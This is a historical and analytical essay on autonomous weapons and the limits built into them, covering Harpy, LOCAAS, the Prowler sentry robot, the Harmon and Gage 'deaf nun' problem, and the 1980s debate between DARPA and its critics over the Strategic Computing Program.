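A later American weapon is better evidence of official caution. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but Work says that defence leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially as the search grew larger or longer. A data link could have let a person decide whether to attack, but it would have added cost and given the enemy something new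 to attack.

### Harpy's list of radars

Harpy is a loitering munition that attacks radars. Israel Aircraft Industries (now Israel Aerospace Industries) developed it in the late 1980s, mainly to destroy the radars that guide anti-aircraft missiles, so that crewed aircraft can follow more safely. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts weapons of Harpy's class among those that can select and engage targets under defined conditions.

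For Harpy, the crew sets most of those conditions before launch. They load a list of the types of radar it may attack and give it an area to patrol. Harpy then circles there for up to a few hours. Its receiver measures features of incoming radar signals, such as frequency, pulse length and the interval between pulses. When a signal matches an entry on the list, Harpy dives at the source and explodes. If the radar goes silent during the dive, Harpy can climb away and resume its search. If it finds nothing before its time runs out, it self-destructs.

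The echoes the TASM used showed only that something was there and roughly how large it was, while a radar's own signal can show which model of radar sent it. Land-based radars also move more slowly than ships, if they move at all, so the search area does not have to grow with every minute of flight.

Missing a target also matters less for Harpy than it did for the TASM, which failed if it passed a silent warship. A radar operator can escape Harpy by turning the radar off, but a radar that is off cannot guide missiles at aircraft. Harpy can therefore succeed without hitting anything, as long as it stays overhead and the operators fear it.

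Even so, Harpy's receiver cannot identify which country owns a radar, just as CAPTOR could not identify which country owned a submarine. The list can exclude a type of radar but not one country's radars of that type, so operators have to exclude those through their choice of patrol area.

False matches can also be more common than engineers expect. Hatch and colleagues give an example from the land-attack Tomahawk, which found its position by comparing the ground below with stored maps. For one map in New England, the contractor used a few statistics, such as the roughness of the terrain, to put the chance of a false match at four in a million. William Spohn, an analyst at the laboratory, compared the possible flight paths, found that some looked alike, and put the chance at about 50 percent. Over the next year and a half, aircraft carrying the system flew over the mapped area 15 times and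 got a wrong position seven times. Testing a radar list against each listed signal, but not against the other signals in the area, carries a similar risk.

Israel exported Harpy to China, India, South Korea and Turkey, among other countries. The 1994 sale to China led to a serious quarrel with the United States ten years later, when China sent Harpy equipment back to Israel for what Israel called maintenance and American officials called an upgrade. The officials feared that China would use the weapons against Taiwan, and the United States suspended cooperation on some joint arms projects. In 2005 Israel reportedly returned the equipment without upgrading it, and agreed to consult Washington about sensitive exports.

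The quarrel was over who owned the weapon and whom it might be used against, not over its lack of an operator. But those questions also affect the built-in constraint, because whoever controls the target list decides what Harpy attacks. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service, and wants officials to certify designs before they award contracts. Certification could test how well Harpy's receiver tells one radar from another, but it could not guarantee that a later owner would load a careful list or choose an empty patrol area.

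### Who is standing beside the radar?

Noel Sharkey, then a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, raised an objection that applies to Harpy even when its list is perfect. In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (Sharkey, 2009), he argued that no robot had the sensors to tell combatants from civilians. A programmer could write the instruction "if civilian, do not shoot", but the law has no definition of a civilian that a computer could apply. The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians mainly by what they are not.

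Sharkey's main example was the BLU-108, an American submunition that releases four small warheads called Skeets. The Skeets use infrared and laser sensors to find hot objects of a certain height, which can be buses and lorries as well as tanks. If an air force dropped BLU-108s on a civilian area, the Skeets would attack the traffic. Sharkey concluded that only accurate targeting by people kept the weapon within the law.

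Harpy's target signature is narrower than a Skeet's, because a bus does not transmit like an air-defence radar. The objection still holds for everything around the target, because a matching signal does not show who is near the radar. The ICRC gives the example of a radar on a structure that civilians also use.

The usual reply is that the commander has to account for this when choosing the area. Schmitt and Thurnher, who taught law at the US Naval War College and opposed a ban on autonomous weapons, argue in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that such a weapon is never entirely free of humans. Somebody must program it to work within specified parameters, and an operator must decide to use it in a particular place. By this reasoning, a commander who sends Harpy over a town is responsible for what is near the town's radars.

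They also call a ban premature because "no such weapons have even left the drawing board". That was wrong by the Pentagon definition they quote, because the TASM had already entered and left service and Israel had been exporting Harpy for years. The mistake weakens their case for waiting but not their point about the commander.

Sharkey had granted part of that point. If a robot were confined to a "kill box", the American military term for a bounded attack area, he thought the law could treat its use like a bombing mission. He worried about range. A BLU-108 covers 820 feet all around, whereas a mobile weapon can roam until its fuel runs out. If 820 feet is a radius, LOCAAS could search an area about 800 times as large, or 62 square miles.

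So the disagreement is largely about how much a commander can know at launch. For a single hilltop radar and a ten-minute flight, recent photographs might be enough. For a two-hour patrol over a whole district, the commander needs to know every place where a listed radar might be turned on, including places a truck-mounted radar might drive to in the meantime. Assigning responsibility for all of these places, as the reply does, does not give the commander that knowledge.

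The decision not to field LOCAAS supports Sharkey here. People would have set the search area, the weapon had a library of approved targets, and tests had succeeded, but defence leaders still thought the risk too high. They were particularly worried about larger areas and longer searches, so their decision does not mean that every such weapon is unacceptable. A small kill box with a short time limit avoids much of that risk, but the weapon would then miss some of the mobile targets that made LOCAAS worth building.

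### Putting people back in contact

Israel's later designs allowed operators more control but did not require it. Harop, a successor to Harpy shown publicly in 2009, has a camera and a data link that let an operator watch video, select a target and call off the attack if civilians come into view. This partly answers Sharkey's objection, since a camera may show a playground beside a radar, though not the people inside a building. But Harop can also home in on radar signals by itself, and Harpy NG, an updated version of the original, still attacks without an operator.

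The case for keeping that option rests on the weakness of the link. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that enemies can jam satellite communications or attack them electronically, and they expected future combat to become too fast for operators to keep up. Both arguments are stronger for a weapon that flies towards enemy air defences than for one that patrols a quiet coast. (Drones with learned recognition raise the same problem when they lose their radio link.)

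The Tomahawk version that entered service in 2004 also has a satellite link, through which it can receive new instructions and send back pictures from its camera while it circles. The navy has since developed the Maritime Strike Tomahawk, which has a seeker for moving ships. On 28 February 2026 the destroyer USS Spruance launched Tomahawks in Operation Epic Fury. According to Army Recognition's *US Navy's USS Spruance Destroyer Fires New Maritime Strike Tomahawk Missile* (2026), images showed at least one missile with a black coating consistent with the new version.

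That missile has a range of about 1,000 miles. If it flies at the speed of the older Tomahawks, it takes about 1.8 hours to cover that distance, and a 30-knot ship can travel 55 nautical miles in that time. The search circle would cover more than 9,000 square nautical miles and contain about 47 neutral ships at the density assumed earlier. If the crew can send the target's updated position ten minutes before the missile arrives, the radius shrinks to five nautical miles and the expected number of neutral ships falls to 0.4. The link can therefore reduce the danger even if nobody approves the final attack, provided the report is accurate and reaches the missile.

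## The Prowler sentry robot, 1983–1985

In June 1984 Robot Defense Systems, a company in Thornton, Colorado, finished the prototype of the Prowler (Programmable Robot Observer With Logical Enemy Response), an armed robot for guarding fences. The prototype looked like a miniature tank on six wheels, was about the size of a pick-up truck, and carried two M60 machine guns and a grenade launcher.

Torpedoes, the anti-ship Tomahawk and Harpy attacked ships or radars, but a sentry's targets are mostly people. The company let each customer decide whether a human had to approve the shooting.

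### Human permission as an optional extra

Rogers (1984) reported in the Newsweek article *Birth of the Killer Robots* that the finished Prowler would have microcomputers, artificial intelligence software and distance sensors. It would use these to patrol the edge of a military base or airfield and identify intruders. Buyers would specify the sensors and weapons, and whether the robot needed permission from a person at a remote monitoring station before it opened fire.

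Human Rights Watch (2012) later named these options. A "human-in-the-loop" weapon uses force only on a human command, while a "human-out-of-the-loop" weapon selects targets and uses force with no human input. (Between them is the "human-on-the-loop" weapon, which acts by itself but can be overridden by a person supervising it.) The Prowler would have been an autonomous weapon only if it did not have to wait for permission.

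Walt Lee, the company's marketing coordinator, told Newsweek that he did not foresee lethal weapons on Prowlers in the United States, and that any American Prowler that did carry them would always need a human in the loop. But he added that other countries did not have "the same political or moral considerations". The safeguard was therefore optional, and the company evidently expected some customers to go without it.

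The prospective buyers were mostly in the Middle East. Bechtel National, a large construction firm, had proposed the company's robots for a security installation in a country that Rogers does not name. A royal family in the region was considering spending $4 million, enough for about 20 robots at the likely price of $200,000 each. Iran and Iraq, which were at war with each other, had also sent the company inquiries.

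Bechtel's security specialist, Don Davis, said a round-the-clock guard could cost up to $300,000 a year at a military post that needed highly trained people. At that cost, a robot would pay for itself in eight months if it replaced the guard completely and cost nothing to run.

Requiring human permission to fire reduces these savings, because someone then has to staff the monitoring station day and night. If that costs as much as the guard did, a single robot saves nothing. With 20 robots under one operator, supervision costs only $15,000 per robot per year, but in a large attack many of them may need permission at once. Buyers therefore have a financial reason to drop the requirement or to have one person supervise many robots. They also have a military reason to drop it, because a robot that needs permission cannot fire if an attacker jams its radio link.

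Hague Convention VIII had required every anchored mine to become harmless when it broke loose, whichever navy bought it. A law could have similarly required a permission lock on every armed robot. Without such a law, the lock protected only the people the customer wanted to protect.

Some people in the business were uneasy about arming robots. Davis himself called security robots crude devices that should not necessarily be trusted with lethal weapons. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie-Mellon University, doubted that anyone would allow "an armed thing as stupid as a robot" near humans. He was then trying to teach a robot to recognise and open a door, so he knew how little such machines could perceive.

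Moravec received funding from Denning Mobile Robotics, a Massachusetts company whose guard robots were unarmed. Denning was about to test a robot that would patrol prison corridors at night, tell stray inmates to stay put and alert the human guards. Its vice president of marketing, Benjamin Wellington, doubted that Denning would ever arm its robots, because a company guarding a Sears store can't shoot someone for being in the wrong place.

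The unarmed approach had at least one success. Tech Monitor reports that a Denning robot at a Boston exhibition centre set off an alarm at the front desk, and that the guard and a colleague then scared two men away. One incident is little evidence of reliability. According to the Computer History Museum's *Sentry robot*, neither the product nor the company succeeded.

Rogers thought that the warm reception for the Prowler was evidence against Moravec's doubt. He ended by suggesting that it might be time to update Asimov's laws, since it was naive to assume that armies would not use robots in war. The rule he proposed, that nobody should ever give a robot the ability to start its own army, would not have protected a person whom a Prowler found at a fence.

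### What the Prowler did in tests

*Do military robots have a future in land warfare?* (Geisenheyner, 1989) gives the most detailed description of a patrol. The robot followed a programmed path and used a laser range-finder to keep a set distance from the fence. When its infrared or television sensors detected a break in the fence, it stopped to investigate. The operator watched the pictures on a monitor and chose a response, which could be a spotlight and a loudspeaker warning or a burst from the machine guns.

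Geisenheyner also writes that the newest Prowlers could aim automatic fire at any intruder, given suitable software and sensors. The computer would store images of potential enemies and fire at whatever matched them. In practice, the people in charge kept the robots on a "tight data-link leash" because they did not want to risk a machine shooting at everything its program defined as hostile.

Geisenheyner's account of the automatic mode may describe a plan rather than a working system. He treats Robot Defense Systems as an active company in 1989, but Gage (1995), in *UGV History 101*, says it went out of business in 1986. Gage is the more reliable source because he worked on robots for the US Navy and relies on a 1988 encyclopedia article about sentry robots. Geisenheyner may have been using old sales literature.

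Gage lists only modest tests. In October 1984 a Prowler followed a slightly modified fence line by itself for the US Army. It had only a limited ability to avoid obstacles, and a human operator watching by video could override its computers. In 1985 it fired missiles and machine guns by remote control. The version that could fire without human permission was apparently offered for sale but never built. Neither Gage nor Geisenheyner mentions a sale to Bechtel, the royal family or anyone else, and neither describes a Prowler that fired without a human command.

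According to Gage, Congress directed the armed forces in December 1987 not to put weapons on robots. This stopped the army's plans for the Teleoperated Mobile Anti-Armor Platform (TMAP), even though a soldier steered the vehicle with a joystick and watched its camera feed through a fibre-optic cable. The army gave the vehicle a reconnaissance mission instead and renamed it the Teleoperated Mobile All-Purpose Platform.

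The direction kept missiles off the TMAP, but TMAPs and a similar vehicle still marked targets for laser-guided missiles and artillery shells in a live-fire demonstration in September 1989. The direction does not seem to have covered every armed robot. Gage also reports that a remotely operated vehicle managed by the Marine Corps fired a heavy machine gun in a series of demonstrations that began in May 1988.

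### The deaf nun and the disguised soldier

Gage had helped to set out the engineering problem in September 1984, three months after the Newsweek article. He was then at the Naval Ocean Systems Center, a navy laboratory in San Diego. In *Current Technical Research Issues of Autonomous Robots Employed in Combat*, Harmon and Gage (1984) asked how to program an infantry robot to tell a deaf nun from a Soviet soldier pretending to be one. They added that if the enemy discovered the weakness, the robots might face 10,000 soldiers dressed as nuns.

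The example comes from Harmon and Gage's discussion of reliability. A robot can fail because of a manufacturing flaw or battlefield damage. It can also work as its designer intended and still do something its user did not want, because the designer had a different problem in mind. Harmon and Gage expected this to get worse as situations moved further from the ones the designer had planned for. With crewed weapons, designers could rely on the crew to adapt to such situations.

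They handled ordinary faults with redundancy, such as several components that vote, or six wheels with separate drives. Redundancy does not help with the nun, because three cameras that all show a nun's habit give the robot no more information than one.

A sentry usually tests a stranger by calling out a challenge, but that would not work in this example. Neither the nun nor the soldier would answer, because she can't hear and he is pretending to be a deaf woman. Infrared sensors would detect both as warm bodies. The two might walk differently, but the soldier could practise the nun's walk.

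A sensor that could detect a rifle under cloth would be more useful, because a soldier needs a weapon for most kinds of attack. It would still miss an unarmed scout, and it might mistake a nun's metal bucket for a weapon. Opening fire would show that the figure was hostile, but only after the attack had begun.

Even a good weapon detector would not settle whether the robot should fire. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of soldiers disguised as nuns and 5 per cent of real nuns, and one in a thousand people dressed as nuns is a soldier. A robot that fired at everyone flagged would kill about 55 nuns for each soldier. Now suppose the enemy has learned that nuns get through, and 999 in a thousand people dressed as nuns are soldiers. Even someone the detector did not flag would then have about a 99 per cent chance of being a soldier.

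The right response to the same sensor reading therefore depends on how many enemy soldiers are disguising themselves as nuns at the time, which no sensor on the robot measures. A human sentry would probably suspect a disguise if more than a hundred nuns approached. A programmer could add a rule about large numbers of nuns, but only after thinking of the possibility, and the enemy could then disguise soldiers as priests instead.

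### When no sensor reading can settle it

The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires that a person be considered a civilian in case of doubt. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but the rule also makes practical sense for a robot. A human sentry who waits too long may die, but if a robot waits too long, its owner may lose a $200,000 machine and suffer whatever damage the intruder does behind the fence. That damage could be far greater at a nuclear weapons store than at a warehouse.

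A robot that holds fire could still block the way, switch on a spotlight, call a human operator and display a written order to turn back, which a deaf nun could read. If the figure leaves, the base is safe and nobody has to identify them. If the figure keeps coming, the operator can send a patrol. The operator may be no better than the robot at recognising a nun on a small screen, but can telephone the convent to check.

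Enemy soldiers could exploit this default, as Harmon and Gage feared, by dressing as nuns and using the delay to get closer. They could also exploit a default of firing, by driving real civilians towards the fence and filming what happens. Holding fire is the safer choice where human guards are near enough to respond. At a remote pipeline with no guards for 50 miles, it would protect civilians but not the pipeline, and this is the kind of site where a buyer would be most tempted to leave out the human.

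Siuru (1989), in *Robo warriors*, asked whether robots would take prisoners. A soldier surrendering to a Prowler has no operator to signal to, so the machine itself has to detect that he has given up. If it held fire and called a guard by default, he would at least stay alive until someone arrived.

This assumes that the robot can detect its own uncertainty. Harmon and Gage insisted that a reliable robot must detect when it can no longer perform its task and report this to its user. Doing so is routine for a broken wheel or a dead camera. In the case of the nun, however, every part is working, and the software may classify her with complete confidence even if it is wrong.

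Engineers could program the robot to compare each situation with those it has encountered before and call for help when the difference is large. If two people a day normally use the road, the robot would call for help when 10,000 nuns appeared, but might not for a single nun. If its communication link has failed, the robot can't call for help, so its designers have to decide beforehand whether it stops or carries on.

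### An enemy inside the software

Harmon and Gage also worried that enemies could alter the robot instead of disguising themselves. An autonomous robot has to respond to its surroundings in ways that its programmers can't predict, and each kind of interaction could give an enemy a way to alter it. They wrote that existing computer security methods offered no complete or even satisfactory solution.

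They worried most about robots that control firepower. A compromised computer may reveal secrets, but a compromised armed robot can also attack friendly troops whose systems are sound. They thought imperfect security might be tolerable for limited uses, but that no army should use such robots widely in combat without proof that an enemy could not break into or corrupt them.

Anyone who can rewrite the robot's software can change the limits written into it, for example by deleting the rule that protects nuns or redrawing the boundary of the area where the robot may fire. An intruder who can send a false approval over the link can also get around the need for human permission. The depth ceiling of the Mark 24 torpedo had no such weakness, because nobody could reach its pressure gauge once it was in the water.

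Harmon and Gage do not discuss capture, but capture would make the problem worse. An enemy who captured a sentry robot could test it at leisure and learn, rather than guess, that it lets nuns through.

Neither man opposed armed robots. They expected autonomous robots to change combat at least as much as any other single technology had. In 1986, a robot that Harmon worked on in San Diego could follow a walking person by itself. They argued for caution partly because they thought early failures would put off military users, cut funding and slow the whole field. They warned users not to mistake a successful demonstration for a weapon that was nearly ready. The Prowler's fence-line test took place the following month.

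### Fulsang's case for moving sooner

A year later, Fulsang (1985) argued in *Robots on the Battlefield* that the military was being too cautious and that such robots were feasible in the near future. He managed programme development for combat and security systems at Odetics, a Californian robot maker, so he had a commercial interest in early orders. He also had military reasons, since the Warsaw Pact outnumbered NATO and the American population aged 18 to 25 was due to fall by 20 per cent by 2000.

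Fulsang's main argument was that a robot needed only a three-dimensional map of the ground to cross open country, so it did not have to wait for computers that could understand pictures. According to the estimates he cited, a robot that understood images well enough to make the crossing would need at least 6,500 rules and about 100 billion operations per second, a hundred times what computers could then manage. With a map, it could go around rocks and trees without telling them apart. ODEX, a six-legged robot built by Odetics, could already climb a staircase of unfamiliar dimensions without any concept of a staircase.

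He made a similar argument about targets, saying that it was already easier to classify a vehicle by its signature than to have a computer interpret an image of it. He wrote that experimental radars could distinguish an American M60 tank from a Soviet T-64 and would soon be compact enough for a vehicle. He gave no error rate for them.

The argument about rocks and trees works because the robot should do the same thing with both. A nun and a disguised soldier call for opposite actions, so a robot that will shoot one of them has to tell them apart. Tanks are easier, because an M60 and a T-64 differ physically and any enemy tank is a military objective by nature. But as with submarines and radars, a tank's model does not always show who owns it, since Iran and Israel both had M60s.

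So Fulsang's evidence supports an anti-tank robot much better than it supports an armed sentry. Siuru describes one such anti-tank robot, the Fire Ant, a simple design from Sandia National Laboratories. A soldier drove it into position and aimed it by remote control, and its computer then did the arming and firing. It could hit a moving armoured vehicle up to 550 yards away, but firing also destroyed the robot. Because it had only one shot, and a human had already chosen the place and direction, a mistake could hit one vehicle at most.

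Fulsang agreed with Harmon and Gage on some points. He wanted robots to diagnose their own faults so that they would not attempt missions they could no longer carry out. He also thought it would "probably be many years" before anyone permitted a robot to seek out and destroy an enemy with complete autonomy, especially with friendly troops nearby.

This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his plan. He wanted one officer, who would probably also command a human company or platoon, to handle at least a squad of robots without giving them detailed instructions. If ten robots each found a target every ten minutes, the officer would have to approve or refuse one attack a minute during a battle. Either the approvals would become a formality or the robots would spend much of their time waiting.

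His forecast of early feasibility proved too optimistic. Geisenheyner reports that the army concluded in 1986 that the technology was not mature enough for a robotic combat vehicle, and that soldiers and budget officials still had "grave reservations" in 1989 about armed robots that might escape human control. *Introduction to Robotics*, an army report (Rose, 1991), still listed robot sentries and robot weapon systems among the machines that engineers might develop once the technology was good enough.

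## The dispute over the Strategic Computing Program, 1983–1989

On 28 October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, issued its plan for the Strategic Computing Program, an effort to give American forces computers that could see, understand speech and reason. DARPA expected the program to cost about $600 million over five years, starting with $50 million in 1984.

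DARPA's main argument for the program was that war is unpredictable and existing computers handled unexpected events poorly. Its critics agreed on both points but saw them as reasons to keep computers away from decisions to attack.

### A radar that lost four aircraft

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) illustrates the problem with an air-defence radar from a recent war. Its designers meant it to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre. The enemy, who owned the same model, sent aircraft in groups of four that split up as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of each group until it had lost all four. The solution was logically simple, but troops in the field could not enter it. Engineers had to write new software at home and fly it out to the radars, which took several days.

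DARPA hoped to avoid such delays with expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as a list of rules. The rules are separate from the rest of the program, so people can change them quickly.

DARPA proposed three projects to drive the research, one for each service. The army's was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, which would find its own way across country. The air force's was a "pilot's associate" that would monitor the aircraft and advise the pilot. The navy's was a battle management system that would predict what an enemy might do and suggest to a carrier group's commander how to respond.

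The land vehicle had the most ambitious perception requirements. DARPA imagined a scout that could travel 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. Its vision system alone would need computing power on the scale that Fulsang later cited, and the computers would have to fit into 15 cubic feet and use less power than an electric kettle.

DARPA's forecasts went beyond scouting. It wrote that instead of simple guided missiles, "we might launch completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" on complex, far-ranging reconnaissance and attack missions. This was only a possibility, but DARPA also listed "weapons delivery" among the missions that autonomous land vehicles could support.

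### Rules of engagement as one criterion among several

DARPA described in detail how an autonomous vehicle should plan a route, avoid obstacles and recognise landmarks, but it set no comparable requirements for when an armed vehicle may fire or what it must never fire at. Unlike a scout, a vehicle that delivers weapons needs such limits.

Elsewhere in the plan, DARPA reported that commanders were particularly worried about how autonomous systems would behave in the transition from peace to war, when the rules of engagement may change quickly. A more capable computer might apply a new rule more sensibly, but someone would still have to send it the rule.

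The battle management system was to rank possible actions by criteria such as protecting friendly forces, damaging the enemy and following the rules of engagement. DARPA did not explain how the system would combine these criteria. If it added them into a single score, a forbidden attack could outrank a permitted one. For example, an attack that gained 10 points for damage and lost 4 for breaking a rule would score 6 and beat a permitted attack worth 5. For the rule to work as a prohibition, the software would have to exclude the forbidden attack before scoring. In DARPA's design, a commander would make the final choice and could reject the forbidden attack, but only if the display made the breach clear.

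### What the Autonomous Land Vehicle could see

The aerospace company Martin Marietta won the contract to build the land vehicle in August 1984. Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, describe an ungainly eight-wheeled box, ten feet high, with its sensors in a single large eye at the front. To follow a road, it repeated four steps:

1. A video camera took a colour image of the road ahead.
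2. The vision software found the edges of the road and calculated a line of points down the middle.
3. The reasoning software compared this line with earlier ones and, if it seemed reliable, turned it into a path.
4. The control software compared the path with the vehicle's position and steered.

In its first demonstration, in May 1985, the vehicle covered 1,016 metres of road near Denver in 1,060 seconds. That is about 3.5 kilometres an hour, slower than most people walk. Its vision software guided it for 870 metres, or 86 per cent of the way. If that software failed or produced a doubtful result, the reasoning software could make up a road from stored data so that the vehicle kept going. The reasoning software overrode the vision software 18 times, mostly for less than a metre.

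This was a sensible way to get a vehicle down an empty test road, but a weapon with the same design would fill gaps in its sensor data with predictions. Harmon and Gage had wanted a robot to alert its user when it could no longer do its task.

The vehicle improved quickly. In the summer of 1987 it drove cross-country on a route it had chosen itself, avoiding gullies, bushes and rocks, which no autonomous vehicle had done before. That November it averaged 14 kilometres an hour on the road, with a top speed of 20, a third of the speed in DARPA's plan. It also steered around plastic dustbins at up to 8 kilometres an hour.

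But its performance varied with the light, sometimes from one test to the next. Tree shadows, asphalt patches and dirt tracked onto the road by other vehicles all confused it. In autumn, when the sun was low, so did the glitter from polished pebbles in the road surface. A smaller vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University sometimes mistook tree trunks for roads because the trunks had the sharp edges its software looked for, so the researchers had to mark the road with masking tape.

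Martin Marietta had not anticipated how hard it would be to steer by sight. Its engineers found they needed different road-following programs for different conditions. One assumed the ground was flat, while another could handle hills but not curves. In 1991 the Carnegie Mellon researchers still held that no single system could cope with every kind of road.

Many constraints on firing depend on perception, which was the vehicle's weak point. It mistook a tree for a road and could hardly have distinguished a soldier from a farmer. But the vehicle never carried a weapon, so its record does not show how well a built-in constraint would have worked.

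### How the critics used the same premise

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) grew out of a mailing list at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. Its members included people who knew military computing well. Severo Ornstein, a co-founder, had worked on SAGE, the American air-defence network of the 1950s. In 1984 he, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman published an assessment of DARPA's plan. Their argument from the unpredictability of war runs roughly as follows:

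1. A computer system can be relied on only in situations that its makers anticipated, or in ones sufficiently like them.
2. War keeps producing situations that nobody anticipated, partly because each side tries to surprise the other.
3. Artificial intelligence does not remove the limit in the first premise, because people still choose the rules and concepts it works with.
4. So an artificially intelligent system will sometimes act wrongly in war, and nobody can list the occasions in advance.
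5. Where a wrong action could be catastrophic, people should not leave the decision to such a system.

DARPA's radar story supports the first two premises, so the dispute is about the third. An expert system might have let troops correct the radar in an hour rather than several days. But someone would still have had to notice the new tactic and work out a rule for it, and by then the radar would already have lost track of some aircraft.

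DARPA hoped that its machines would eventually learn from experience, which would weaken the third premise because people would not have to write every rule. A machine that learns may still meet something unlike anything it has learned from, and an enemy has good reason to make that happen. The critics' argument applied fully to the expert systems of 1984, which used handwritten rules.

The argument also applies to a coded prohibition, because somebody has to write that too. Suppose a robot must not fire on vehicles that display a red cross. It could still fire on an ambulance whose markings are covered in mud and kill the patients inside, and it would spare an enemy troop carrier with a red cross painted on it.

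Roland and Shiman report that CPSR's objections went beyond reliability. Members suspected that a scout vehicle would soon become a robot tank, and they asked who would program its rules of engagement and what computer would detect women and children in its path. DARPA had not answered either question in its description of the vehicle.

### When a correct program does the wrong thing

Some computer scientists hoped to make software trustworthy by proving mathematically that it was correct. Such a proof shows that for every input that meets certain conditions, the program's output meets certain other conditions. Together these conditions form the specification. In *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), Smith argued that a proof of this kind leaves out the most important relationship:

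1. A program does not deal with the world directly. It deals with a model of the world, made up of categories such as "missile" or "truck".
2. Every model leaves something out, since a model that included everything would be no simpler than the world itself.
3. The specification describes what the program should do in terms of the model.
4. A proof of correctness shows that the program matches the specification.
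5. So a program that somebody has proved correct can still do the wrong thing, if the model misdescribes the world.

Smith's example was a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large Soviet missile attack because its radar had detected the rising moon. The officers who assessed the warning doubted it, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Nobody had allowed for echoes from the moon, and a proof that the software matched its specification would not have revealed the omission.

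Sharkey's instruction "if civilian, do not shoot" illustrates the consequence for weapons. The program can check only the label it has given a person, and an engineer might prove that it never fires when that label is "civilian". Suppose 1,000 civilians walk past and the program labels 20 of them as soldiers. The proof is still valid, but the program could shoot those 20 without violating its specification.

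A better sensor might reduce the number from 20 to two. It would not help if the designers had defined "soldier" as anyone carrying a rifle, because that mistake is in the specification and can't be detected by a proof that the program meets its specification.

This does not mean that every built-in limit will fail. The model matches the world more closely when the limit concerns something the weapon can measure directly, such as the Mark 24 torpedo's depth. Even there, the designers had to assume that friendly vessels would stay above the torpedo's depth ceiling. Smith's argument is most useful for showing that after people prove the software enforces a limit, they still have to check whether the limit covers what they wanted to prevent.

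### Parnas and the test that nobody could run

In June 1985 David Parnas, a software engineer who had long advised the US Navy, resigned from a panel on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative. President Reagan had announced the initiative in March 1983 as a proposal for a system to shoot down Soviet ballistic missiles. It was separate from the Strategic Computing Program, but both relied on computers to act in war. DARPA had called missile defence an extreme case, in which events would move so fast that "almost complete reliance" on automated systems was likely.

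Parnas did not object to military work in general. He argued that nobody could justifiably trust this particular software:

1. Large programs contain mistakes, and programmers find many of the serious ones only after people start to use the programs in earnest.
2. Success in one test says little about nearby cases, because a tiny change in the input can send a program down a completely different path. (A bridge that holds ten lorries will also hold nine.)
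3. A realistic test of missile defence would require a full-scale attack, with decoys and tactics that the enemy had kept secret.
4. A real attack would be over too soon for anyone to correct the software.
5. So the system would have to work the first time, and nobody could have good grounds for confidence that it would.

The conclusion is that the United States would have had to trust the software to protect its cities without knowing whether it would work.

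The test would be demanding even for a single prohibition. If a robot passes 400 independent tests in a row, an engineer can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate in those conditions is below about 0.75 per cent. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a million cases, the engineer would need about three million tests without a failure. Martin Marietta ran more than 400 tests of its land vehicle in the two months before a demonstration in June 1986, including 60 runs over the whole track. Engineers could learn much more from those tests about how the vehicle would perform on that track at that time of year than on a different road in October.

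Some limits are much easier to test than missile defence. Engineers can drive a robot across a boundary thousands of times in peacetime, without an enemy, and check that its gun locks each time. They should also try jamming the robot's positioning equipment. A rule against firing on people who surrender is much harder to test. Volunteers can raise their hands on a training ground, but they will not behave like terrified soldiers, some of whom may be wounded or unable to drop their weapons. Parnas's objection therefore applies most strongly to limits that depend on how people behave in battle.

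### The case for the machines

DARPA argued that people already performed badly in modern war. It said that pilots were regularly overwhelmed by the information they used to make life-or-death decisions and by the dozens of switches on their controls. A more general reply to the critics is that people make mistakes too. If tired crews attack the wrong vehicle three times in a hundred and a machine does so twice, insisting that crews make the decision will lead to more deaths.

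That reply is sound if the numbers are known, but in the 1980s nobody had measured how often an autonomous vehicle would attack the wrong target, because no such vehicle was ready to test. An average can also hide how machines fail. A trick that fools one gun crew may not fool the next, but every radar of the model in DARPA's story had the same weakness, so the enemy could use one trick against all of them.

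A second reply was that engineers could test software in stages. DARPA planned to build the pilot's associate in increments and evaluate each with combat pilots in full-mission simulators before it went into a research aircraft. The navy went further with one of its battle management systems. Developers set up a test version near the operational centre at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii, where it received the same data as the headquarters but could not affect real operations. Officers tried it and reported its faults, and the developers improved it. Roland and Shiman judge the system the most successful of the programme's original applications.

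This arrangement answers much of Parnas's first premise, because the software ran on real data with real users before anyone depended on it. It answers his third less well, because the fleet was at peace and no enemy was trying to deceive it. Supporters of missile defence had a reply to the third premise from the Eastport Group, a panel that advised the missile-defence office. The panel proposed dividing the defence into loosely coordinated parts, so that engineers could test a few and infer how the rest would perform.

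Four prominent computer scientists debated the question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1985. Jacky recalls in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a summary of his writings from the time, that the debate made the national press. The Eastport proposal would have made individual parts easier to test and a software crash in one less likely to bring down the others, but it would not have helped against a decoy that fooled every part in the same way.

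The third reply was that the machines would assist people rather than replace them. In DARPA's design, the pilot's associate would take over routine chores so that the pilot could think about tactics, and the battle management system would explain its reasons to a commander, who would then decide. This is a good answer for those two projects, though the associate could start some actions on its own if the pilot had arranged this beforehand. It does not cover the autonomous attack vehicles in DARPA's forecast, which would have nobody to assist.

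Senators Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden asked DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, in the Senate how much time the United States would have to decide whether to fire at missiles that had just been launched, and whether the president could realistically make that decision. Cooper called the question hypothetical and grew irritated. Biden told him that he did not want the missile-defence programme in the hands of a man like him. Members of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) came to the same view about Strategic Computing. Cooper did not expect the missile-defence technologies to succeed in his lifetime, and had been glad to hand several of them to another office.

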